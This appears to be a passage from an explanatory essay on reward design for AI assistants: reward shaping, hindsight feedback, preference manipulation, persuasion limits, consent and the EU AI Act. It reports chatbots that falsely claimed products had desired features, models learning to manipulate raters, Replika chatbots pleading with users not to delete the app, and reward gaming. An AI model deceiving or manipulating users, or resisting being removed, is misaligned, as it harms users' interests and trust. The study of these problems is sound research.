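A value model can speed up training, but its predictions must not become the new target. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a way of using them that avoids this, called potential-based reward shaping. The developer gives each state $s$ of the conversation a potential $\Phi(s)$, which here is the predicted chance that the user will have no regret. At each step the system receives its ordinary reward plus

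$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the assistant's reply, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that sets the weight of later rewards. In the following example, $\gamma$ is 1, and the outcome reward is 1 if the user has no regrets a week later and 0 otherwise.

| Point reached | Potential | Shaping reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks about the angry message | 0.5 | – | – |
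| Assistant has asked what the user wants to happen | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0 |
| User has decided to wait until morning | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0 |
| A week later, no regret | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the last potential has to be zero because no later step will subtract it. The shaping rewards then add up to −0.5, the negative of the starting potential, whatever happens in between, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous one added. The total reward is 0.5 if the user has no regret and −0.5 if they do. The difference is still 1, so the same behaviour remains best, but the useful replies earn credit sooner. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping leads to the same updates as starting the learner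 with better initial estimates.

Leaving out the subtraction can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point. Similarly, an assistant that earned a bonus whenever a user's outlook improved, but lost nothing when it worsened, could earn more by letting the user's outlook worsen and then improving it again.

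Anderson and colleagues state that shaping helps with credit assignment but not with choosing the objective. If the outcome reward is a poor measure of well-being, shaping helps the system learn to optimise that measure faster.

The guarantee also requires a real outcome reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes adding a shaping term to the task reward from replacing that reward with a learned one, as RLHF does. The theorem doesn't cover replacement. A developer who has no follow-up data and so treats the value model's last prediction as the outcome has replaced the reward. The system is then rewarded for conversations that merely resemble ones that turn out well, much as the model trained on heart reactions learned to say "bye".

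### Feedback in hindsight

Another approach keeps human ratings but collects them after evaluators have seen the consequences of the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that advice can distort a user's expectations of the outcome, so optimising for immediate ratings rewards a system for making users too hopeful. The researchers use a language model to simulate the consequences, because waiting for real ones is slow and exposing people to bad ones is ethically difficult.

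Their main test simulated a shop, where a customer looking for, say, a television with 8K resolution asks a chatbot about three products whose details only the chatbot can see. During training, a larger language model played the customer, chose what to buy and judged which of two conversations was better, either straight after the decision or after learning the simulated result. Each task supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. To measure the true value of the advice, Liang and colleagues scored a purchase that lacked the required feature as −1 and buying nothing as 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable option was $1,000 scored 0.8.

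One chatbot trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value of its advice was −0.71. Chatbots trained this way falsely claimed that products had the features customers wanted. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true value to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants chose whether to buy, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement and rated the service again. Buyers could return the item, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

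| Feedback used in training | First rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, even though one led to nearly three times as much regret. This is good evidence that chatbots with similar approval can lead to very different outcomes, at least when the chatbot has information that the user can't see.

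The simulation did not have to be very accurate. When the small chatbot's own underlying model simulated the consequences, true value was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot's claims can't improve the simulated result. But the chatbot can still steer people towards actions that the simulator overrates. If the simulation wrongly showed friends usually forgiving angry messages, the chatbot would learn to recommend sending them.

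Friendships are also harder to simulate than purchases, because the outcome of a quarrel can't be looked up in a product table and the consequences take longer to appear. A week may be long enough to judge a television, but it is probably too short to judge the end of a friendship. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees $N$ steps ahead, later consequences can distort a comparison between two courses of action by at most a share $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference between them. Suppose each step is a day and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so that each day counts 1% less than the one before. In the worst case, a rating given after a week is off by 92% of that difference, and a rating given after a year is off by less than 3%.

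### Talking a user out of regret

An assistant can game later ratings too. The proofs in *RLHS* assume that the user's preferences stay fixed, so the user applies the same standard when rating the outcome later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) disputes that assumption, because preferences change over time and AI systems help form them. An assistant that keeps talking to the user after the event can raise the rating without improving anything else.

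In the invented figures, half of the users who got validation regret what they did. Suppose the assistant spends the following week telling those with regrets that a real friend would have understood, and three in five of them come to agree. Reported regret falls from 50% to 20%, the same as among users who got the questioning reply. The validating assistant still has the higher approval, so a developer who compares approval and reported regret would choose it, although it has repaired no friendships.

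If consoling replies lower reported regret, training on reported regret makes them more common, even if the assistant doesn't lie or intend this result. Consolation can be the right response, since some people torment themselves over a trivial quarrel, but the follow-up survey records the same answer whether or not consoling the user was right.

Other self-reports have the same weakness. People may report more satisfaction because they now expect less of their friends. Denton and colleagues cite research in which users came to see themselves as more like a chatbot in personality, largely without noticing. Someone who sincerely says "this is who I want to be" may therefore be partly describing the assistant's personality.

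Developers can make such gaming harder. They can ask how the user feels and also whether the two friends still speak, and have someone other than the assistant run the follow-up. They can also record what the user wanted before the first reply and judge the result against that. But factual questions are more intrusive, and judging results against earlier goals would penalise an assistant that gave someone good reasons to change their mind. To tell good reasons from pressure, a developer has to examine how the assistant changed the user's mind, which an outcome score doesn't record.

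## The case for limiting how a system influences its user

Reported regret, life satisfaction and even considered preferences depend on what the user wants and believes, and a system that talks to the user every day can affect both. It could, for example, talk a user out of regret. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should limit how a system may influence its user, whatever target it pursues. In some experiments, models have learned to manipulate the people rating them.

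### When the system can change what the user wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) put the problem in mathematical form in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, in which the system takes an action in each state, the world moves to a new state, and one fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, $\theta$, for the user's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world.

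A developer who adds up the rewards now has to decide which state of mind does the judging. If $x_t$ is what happens at step $t$, and $\theta_0$, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_H$ are the user's initial, current and final states of mind, the obvious candidates are:

$$\text{initial: } \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(x_t) \qquad \text{current: } \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(x_t) \qquad \text{final: } \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(x_t)$$

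Suppose a user wants to exercise in the evenings. Each evening the assistant either leaves the user alone, and the user exercises, or offers a feed of short videos, and the user scrolls. To someone who wants to exercise, an evening of exercise is worth 2 and an evening of scrolling −3. But a single evening of scrolling changes what the user wants. From then on scrolling is worth 4 and exercise 0, until an evening of exercise changes the user back. Over ten evenings, the totals are:

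| Preferences that do the judging | Exercise every evening | Scroll every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20 | −30 |
| Current | 20 | 33 |
| Final | 20 | 40 |

The feed scores −3 on the first evening and +4 on each of the other nine if each evening is judged by the user's preferences at the time. Under the user's final preferences, the first evening also counts as a success, because the user likes scrolling by then. Both rules reward the assistant for drawing the user in, and the user ends up sincerely satisfied.

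Existing systems use something close to these rules. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over many visits follows the current rule. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the final rule, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

The initial rule keeps this user exercising, but it has its own problems. If the assistant learned the user's preferences during a week when the user was hooked on the feed, it would score scrolling at 40 and exercise at 0, and would keep drawing the user back to the feed even after the user wanted to exercise again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The rule can also push people into lives they dislike. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. Under the initial rule, the assistant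 should get him to become a poet and keep him at it, because that was his ambition at the start.

If "exercise" and "scroll" are swapped throughout the example, the user starts out preferring to scroll, the assistant coaxes them into going for a run, and after one run they prefer running. The numbers are the same, so changing the user is still the better choice under the current and final rules and the worse choice under the initial rule. But most people would call this change help. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with other examples, and conclude that mathematics alone may not be enough to determine which influence is legitimate.

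They also examine five less obvious rules, with these results:

| Rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Judge each step by the preferences the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people do better than they would have done alone, and can still make the would-be poet miserable |
| Maximise current satisfaction, but only in ways that leave preferences on their natural course | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
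| Consider only the next step | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Choose one set of preferences as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the user |
| Act only if every possible version of the user would rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The last rule blocks the feed because the user who wants to exercise rates ten evenings of scrolling at −30 and ten of exercise at 20. If the user wanted to scroll instead and the ratings were reversed, the rule would block the run for the same reason.

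These toy examples prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would. However, the developer in these examples is assumed to know all the user's possible preferences and how each action would change them, so more data about users would not remove the difficulty.

### Removing the incentive to change the user

Some proposals try to remove the system's incentive to influence its user without deciding which preferences are right. The simplest is to shorten the horizon, the period over which the system adds up its rewards. By the user's current preferences, three evenings of exercise are worth 6 and three of scrolling 5, so a system that plans three evenings ahead leaves the user alone. Over four evenings the totals are 8 and 9, so a system that plans that far ahead steers the user towards scrolling. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases with two possible sets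 of preferences and an irreversible change between them, that a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile for the system if the changed user yields more reward on average.

A short horizon also rules out useful help that takes time, such as teaching a difficult concept. It can hide harm too, because clickbait wins the next click but loses the user's trust later. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Under the final rule, a short horizon doesn't help at all, since even one evening of scrolling scores 4, compared with 2 for exercise. A short horizon also conflicts with the proposal by Anderson and colleagues to judge assistants over days or weeks, which gives a system more time to benefit from changing the user.

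Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, leave the horizon alone and change what the system gets credit for. A recommender can earn a click by showing people something they already like, or by changing what they like. A path-specific objective gives credit only for effects that don't pass through the user's preferences. In simplified form, the score for an action $a$ is

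$$\text{score}(a) = U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is what the user's preferences would have been if the system had taken some default action $\bar a$ instead. If the default is to leave the user alone, the user in the example would have gone on wanting to exercise. Every evening of scrolling then scores −3, including the evenings when the user has come to enjoy it, and the assistant has no reason to offer the feed.

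The system still responds to changes it didn't seek. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The short route earns a reward of 10, but a person is standing in the way. The long route earns 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective gives up 9 points of reward and takes the long route, because it doesn't use the person's position as a means. If the person falls in by accident, however, it will take the short route.

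Applying path-specific objectives to real users is hard. The developer needs a causal model of how the system affects people, a sensible default action and some way to observe preferences. Except for single-step effects, experiments alone can't identify the quantities involved, so the developer also needs a simulation or further assumptions. Removing the incentive to influence users also doesn't remove the influence. In a simulated recommender, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but some drift remained. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw. The method is safe only if a system's accidental influence is mostly harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

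A penalty on preference shifts deals with accidental influence too, since it applies whether or not the system had an incentive. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They then score each item a user chooses in three ways:

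$$\hat r(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{natural}})$$

Here $\hat r$ is the item's value according to the user's current preferences $u_t$, their initial preferences $u_0$, or the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the initial preferences and the preferences under random recommendations count. In the exercise example, if both weights are 1 and the user's preferences would have stayed the same under random recommendations, the total for scrolling falls from 33 to −27 and the total for exercise rises from 20 to 60.

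In their simulation, the penalty cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised the sum of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05. Some rise was to be expected, because the system trained on that sum. A more informative result is that, judged by users' initial preferences, the unpenalised recommender's choices were worth about zero (−0.08), while the penalised one's were worth 6.21. No real users took part, and the researchers designed the simulation so that manipulating preferences would be rewarded. They also acknowledge that the penalty applies to harmless changes. If "exercise" and "scroll" were swapped, it would stop the assistant from persuading users to exercise.

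### Restricting the means of persuasion

A fitness coach can try to get someone running by explaining what exercise does for sleep, or by telling them that their colleagues laugh at their weight. Both may change the person's preferences in the same way, in which case a penalty on preference shifts would apply equally to both. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) proposes regulating the means of influence instead, restricting manipulation while allowing rational persuasion.

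One reason to limit how a system persuades its user, rather than the results, is that the results depend on the person and are hard to judge in advance. Advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but harm another who is already underweight. People also agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than on which results are bad. Developers can also examine the messages themselves without waiting weeks to find out what happened to the user. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

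El-Sayed and colleagues rank mechanisms of persuasion by how likely each is to cause harm through the process itself. Deception and manipulative strategies, such as fearmongering, gaslighting and threats, rank highest. The middle group consists of human-like behaviour, changes to how the system presents choices, and building trust and rapport, which includes flattery and sycophancy. Personalisation ranks lowest, because fitting an honest argument to the listener doesn't damage their reasoning. A system can reasonably mention speed to a traveller in a hurry and carbon emissions to one who worries about the climate. But personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective, for instance by directing fearmongering at an anxious person.

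To enforce these limits, a developer could instruct the model to avoid particular techniques, train classifiers to detect them, or pay testers to provoke them. Instructions are easy to write but unreliable, and classifiers need labelled examples of a distinction that people find difficult to make. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice, and that their ranking is not an exact science. Their example is a fitness coach who gives a client sound medical reasons and body-shames them in the same session. Still, this approach can allow the explanation about sleep and forbid the remark about colleagues, a distinction that none of Carroll's eight rules can make from the numbers alone.

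Limits on how a system influences its user don't protect people from bad results of honest persuasion. An assistant might give someone accurate reasons to eat better, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. These limits therefore can't replace attention to outcomes.

### Preferences formed within the relationship

The methods described so far examine single messages, or compare a user with the person they would have been without the system. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that both methods become harder to apply when someone has an ongoing relationship with an AI. As assistants remember more about their users and do more for them, people may come to see them as irreplaceable. The relationship then shapes what people want and how they judge the assistant's replies, so a system trained to satisfy those wants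 is also partly changing them. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with a person's goals while accounting for this mutual influence.

The corresponding failure is what they call social reward hacking. A system uses social and emotional cues to shape a user's preferences to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's well-being. For example, chatbots on the companion app Replika have tried to dissuade users from deleting the app. Such pleading may not be necessary, because attachment alone can make leaving painful, as it did for the users who protested against the loss of GPT-4o.

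Long-term use makes path-specific objectives and preference-shift penalties harder to apply, because both need an estimate of what the user would have wanted without the system. That estimate may be reasonable after one evening, but after two years of daily conversation it is largely speculation. Limits on the means of influence face a different problem. People take advice more readily from someone they feel close to, so the same suggestion may have far more force coming from a companion than from a stranger.

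Kirk and colleagues would judge a user's relationship with an AI system by whether it supports three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and connection with others. An assistant might sometimes withhold help so that the user keeps a skill, or avoid becoming a substitute for friends. Developers can check whether a system supports these needs, but they still have to decide when the needs should come before what the user asks for. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate changes of preference are still hard to distinguish from undue influence in practice. Their case is mostly theoretical, and they call for studies of real relationships over time because much of the existing research covers only one session.

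### Testing whether influence was legitimate

Akbulut and colleagues, working mainly at Google DeepMind, tested the process and the result of persuasion separately. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read cards with one-sided information. Afterwards they rated it again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

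In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques to reach a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. They then used a second language model to check the public policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model told not to deceive.

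Yet in public policy, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour. In finance and health, the manipulative instructions worked better on some measures and made no significant difference on others. Conversations that appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those that disparaged other groups were more likely to.

El-Sayed and colleagues argue for targeting the process partly because they think manipulation is likely to lead to harmful results. This finding weakens that reason, because more manipulation did not reliably produce more persuasion, at least in a short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot about invented funds or supplements, or a randomly assigned policy. But it supports testing the process separately, because a developer who measured only changes of opinion in the policy study would have missed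 a more than threefold difference in manipulative replies. The study couldn't measure serious harm because causing it would be unethical.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, instead judge an AI's influence by whether it moves people's opinions in the direction that careful discussion with other citizens would. They take that direction from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of the public states its views, reads balanced briefings, discusses the issues in small groups and questions experts who disagree, then states its views again. This standard doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which opinions are correct.

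The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models from 2025 and measured their views on some of 65 policy proposals before and after. Three-quarters of participants discussed the relevant policy and the rest discussed travel. For each proposal, they compared the average change of opinion with the change in an earlier deliberative poll. The two changes were positively associated, both for questions about US politics (p = 0.02) and for questions about AI chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no significant association among those who discussed travel, so merely chatting to an AI doesn't explain the result.

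The conversations reproduced only some of the polls' effects. Deliberation in the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while talking to the models left it almost unchanged (+0.03). Sycophancy is one possible explanation, since a chatbot may challenge people less than a fellow citizen with opposing views would, but Hewitt and colleagues did not test this.

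User ratings in the study would have given a developer little information about the models' influence. Participants rated DeepSeek-V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most measures. Yet the models did not differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views.

Hewitt and colleagues warn against training models to match deliberative polls. A model could lead users to the same opinions by manipulating them, or it could be penalised for offering a good argument that the poll's participants never heard. The polls also go out of date, and these cover only American opinion. The method is little help with personal decisions, because nobody has held a deliberative poll on whether a particular user should go running or end a friendship.

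### When advice is supposed to change people

All useful advice influences people, and some of it should change what they want. A tutor who doesn't change a student's interests has missed an opportunity, and a therapist may spend months helping someone stop wanting what harms them. Critics argue that if influence itself is the problem, the safest assistant would be one that gives no useful advice.

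The objection is strong against penalties on preference shifts and against objectives that give no credit for changing preferences, because both treat a new love of running much like a new habit of scrolling. These methods suit systems with no good reason to change what people want, such as shopping assistants or video feeds, where the loss is mainly some engagement. In a tutor or a coach, they would suppress much of what the user came for.

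Limits on the means of influence withstand the objection better, because they allow a coach to change someone's habits with evidence and encouragement. But they don't give the system a goal. An assistant could follow every rule of honest persuasion while encouraging a user to keep scrolling, so a developer still has to choose between approval, outcomes or some mixture of the two. Limits on influence are therefore more a restriction on how a system may pursue those targets than an alternative to them.

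A developer also cannot avoid the problem by leaving users alone, since a system that people use every day will affect them whether or not anyone planned it. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe a choice between being cautious, which may mean doing nothing, and judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, which may lead to mistakes. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should count.

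People sometimes ask to be pressured into following through on their plans. Someone who has abandoned three exercise plans may tell an AI coach to shame them into finishing the fourth. A strict limit on how a system may influence its user would require the coach to refuse, even though the user made the request calmly and in pursuit of their own goal.

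## Whether consent makes tailored persuasion acceptable

Suppose a user who has smoked for 15 years tells an assistant, "Get me to stop smoking, by whatever works." From earlier conversations, the assistant has information about the user's young daughter, their money worries and their father's death from lung cancer, including the eulogy it helped write. It could explain how withdrawal works and help the user plan for it. It could also message the user every evening at the time they usually smoke, warn that their daughter will grow up without a parent, or invent a frightening statistic.

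The request seems to allow all of these. If it does, limits on how a system may influence people protect only those who haven't waived them.

### What the user has agreed to

The user has clearly consented to a goal. Whether they have also consented to particular methods is less clear, and they haven't mentioned their personal data at all. They told the assistant about their father to get help with a eulogy, which doesn't give it permission to use his death as leverage. A year later, they may also approve or disapprove of what the assistant did. An assistant can have some of these kinds of consent and lack the others:

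| What the assistant does | Goal | Method | Data | Approval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the daily spending reminders the user asked for, using prices the user supplied | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, they became annoying |
| Sends the blunt reminders the user asked for, but bases them on the eulogy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Invents a statistic for the user's age, which the user gave for the quitting plan | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, the user has quit |
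| Talks a user into quitting who asked only for a household budget | No | No | No | Yes, the user has quit |

Users who approve of persuasion afterwards approve only of what they know about. The user who heard the invented statistic is glad to have quit, but may still believe the statistic.

The philosopher Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, gives a similar example of someone who wants to lose 20 pounds, but not in a single month "by any means necessary". In Lang's view, a person's goal includes wishes about how to reach it. Our smoker did say "whatever works", but people say such things without thinking through the possibilities, so a patient who says it to a doctor hasn't agreed to surgery.

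### The argument for taking the user at their word

A smoker who asks an assistant to persuade them to quit has chosen that goal themselves. People hire coaches to push them and see therapists to change habits they can't change alone, and few would call that manipulation. A smoker who has failed five times with gentle encouragement also has evidence that it doesn't work for them. An assistant that still offers nothing else replaces the user's judgement with the developer's.

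Consent can also turn interference into help, as when someone hides your cigarettes because you asked them to. Lang points out that advertisers, political campaigns and social media already influence people constantly. A personalised adviser at least starts from the user's own commitments and works with their consent and oversight.

This is a good argument for the evening messages, and perhaps for harsh ones, but a weaker one for the invented statistic. A user could agree in general to be lied to, but would then have reason to doubt everything else the assistant said about their health, including its answer to a question about chest pain.

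### How consent can fail

The assistant may have influenced the user's consent. Suppose it spent several weeks describing gentle methods as suitable for people who aren't serious about quitting, and then offered to do "whatever works". The user's agreement would be sincere but would partly result from the assistant's earlier persuasion. Lang warns that people may defer too much to a machine, even about their own values, so that a false claim about them becomes self-fulfilling. For example, a user who is repeatedly told that they respond only to fear may eventually ask the assistant to use it.

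The user may also not know what they are agreeing to. Personalisation makes this worse because, as Lang concedes, it is hard to predict how an adviser fitted to one person will behave or affect that person. A human coach can at least describe how earlier clients reacted to the same treatment.

The usual remedy is to tell users that the assistant is tailoring its arguments to them, so that they can, in theory, make allowances. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment that gives some reason to doubt that they can. The researchers asked 240 American adults with stock-market experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but anonymised, and similar enough that no ranking was clearly correct. Participants then discussed their choice with the language model GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The researchers had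 assigned the model one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of the participant's choice, and told it to present that ranking as its own judgement.

For half the participants, the model adapted its manner to their personality (style-based personalisation). Independently of that split, it tied its arguments to the participant's age, work, income, household and values for half of them (context-based personalisation). It might tell someone, "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". This produced four groups of 60. In every group, the model used the same evidence, argued in the same order and reminded participants that the decision was theirs.

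Context-based personalisation had these effects:

| Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Noticed tailoring to their situation (1–7) | 3.39 | 5.57 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Would return for similar advice (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.29 |

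Swapping two neighbouring companies to match the AI's order counts as a movement of 2, so the difference of 0.5 amounts to one extra swap for every four participants. Style-based personalisation had no reliable effect on decisions, but participants also noticed it much less, so the study doesn't show that an assistant's manner is harmless.

Participants who received context-based tailoring noticed it and felt its influence, yet moved further towards the AI's ranking. Those who disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest, partly because they had the most room to move, even though they rated its ranking as less correct than others did. Tailoring barely changed the ratings, so a developer who looked only at approval would have missed its effect on decisions.

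The experiment didn't directly test disclosure, because Rahman and colleagues didn't compare people who had heard about the tailoring with people who hadn't. They revealed only afterwards that they had assigned the AI's ranking. They cite earlier experiments, though, in which telling people about personalisation or AI authorship failed to remove a message's effect. A changed ranking also doesn't show that anyone was misled, since a person close to retirement may have good reason to care more about risk once the AI mentions it. Participants invested no real money, and their stated likelihood of investing shifted towards the option the AI favoured by about the same amount with tailoring (27.6 points) as without it (27.4).

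The study still suggests that a notice such as "I may use what I remember about your family" wouldn't be enough to make the smoker's consent informed. They could read and believe it without knowing how a message about their daughter would affect them at midnight. The study's participants knowingly supplied their personal details, but nobody told them that the AI would use those details to argue for a ranking.

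Rahman and colleagues recommend showing users what outcome the system is promoting, whose objective that outcome serves, and which personal details changed the argument. They also recommend showing an untailored version alongside the tailored one and letting users remove personal details before the persuasion starts.

### The self who agreed and the self who objects

Three weeks into an attempt to quit smoking, a user writes to the assistant at eleven at night, "I've changed my mind. I like smoking. Leave me alone." The assistant has to decide whether to act on this message or on the user's earlier wish to quit. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. A personalised adviser can "drop anchor" and hold to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever the user values now. The first approach may mean pressing someone who has really changed their mind, and the second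 may mean giving up at every craving.

Lang imagines an adviser with two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they want to become. Its advice aims to narrow the gap. If a smoker rejects its advice to quit, the models may have been wrong from the start, perhaps because the smoker only ever wanted to cut down. The smoker's goal may also have changed. Or they may still want to quit but deny it because they want a cigarette, which is a form of akrasia, or weakness of will.

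Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user question each other and give reasons, to distinguish weakness of will from a real change in the user's goals. The adviser might ask what has changed since the user made the request, and whether they have felt this way before and later regretted it. A sudden, large and poorly explained change of mind needs more support than a small one with an obvious cause. Users' feeling that they are letting themselves down points to weakness of will, while feeling that the old goal is no longer theirs points to real change. If the conversation doesn't settle the matter, the adviser leaves its models as they are.

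By default, Lang's adviser supports the values the user has endorsed after deliberation, but those values can be the wrong ones. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing this is wrong. An adviser that held Huck to his stated values would have told him to turn Jim in.

Co-reasoning is a sensible way for the assistant to work out what the user wants, though Lang's argument is conceptual and doesn't include a test of any system. But the assistant doesn't need to work that out before it stops the evening messages. It can keep assuming the user wants to quit while accepting that it no longer has permission to press them. Otherwise it would have to tell a craving from a change of mind from a few typed lines, and a user who trusts it might accept "that's the nicotine talking" even when it is false.

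The drawback is that the user will be most tempted to stop the messages when the craving is strongest, which is when they wanted help. They could agree in advance to let the assistant ask one question before it stops, such as "Is this about tonight, or about quitting?" That gives them a moment to reconsider without taking away their right to refuse.

### Permission and benefit

Even specific, informed and current consent only permits the assistant to try a method; it isn't evidence that the method works. Suppose 200 smokers give valid consent, half of them to nightly messages about their families and half to a plan for handling cravings. After six months, 12 people in the first group and 20 in the second have quit, and some of those in the first group who still smoke have started hiding it from their families. Because everyone in both groups consented, the developer can't use consent to determine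 which method works better.

Approval afterwards is a poor guide too, because people who quit are likely to credit whatever method they used, and people who fail may blame themselves.

### What EU law prohibits

The AI Act's ban on manipulation depends more on harm than on consent. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or others. A second ban, on systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, also requires significant harm. Companies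 that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. According to the explainer *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but rolled back nothing already in force.

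The wording of the manipulation ban contains no exception for consent, whereas a newer ban on AI-generated intimate images applies only without the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The newer ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

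Under *Recital 29* of the Act, the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, that follows the applicable law and medical standards, for example on explicit consent. Consent therefore doesn't replace professional rules. A clinic's stop-smoking programme might qualify, but a general-purpose assistant probably doesn't become a medical treatment because its user told it to do "whatever works". The same recital also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, so a company couldn't defend itself simply by showing that users knew about the tailoring.

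The most detailed guidance is the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. In the Commission's view, people can make an informed decision only if they understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. The Commission accepts that consent matters in some cases. For example, it doesn't regard a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques as manipulative if the system is transparent and users freely choose it.

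Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it, so significant harm is unlikely. Consent is not part of this reasoning. By contrast, a well-being chatbot that exploited users' weaknesses and led them to exercise dangerously, without rest or water, would fall under the ban even if its provider did not intend this.

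On this reading, the smoker's assistant is probably legal if its messages cause only discomfort. It could be illegal if it told a severely depressed user every night that they were failing their daughter, and the user's original request would not necessarily protect the company. The guidelines are not binding, however. In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the European Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

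### Conditions for relying on consent

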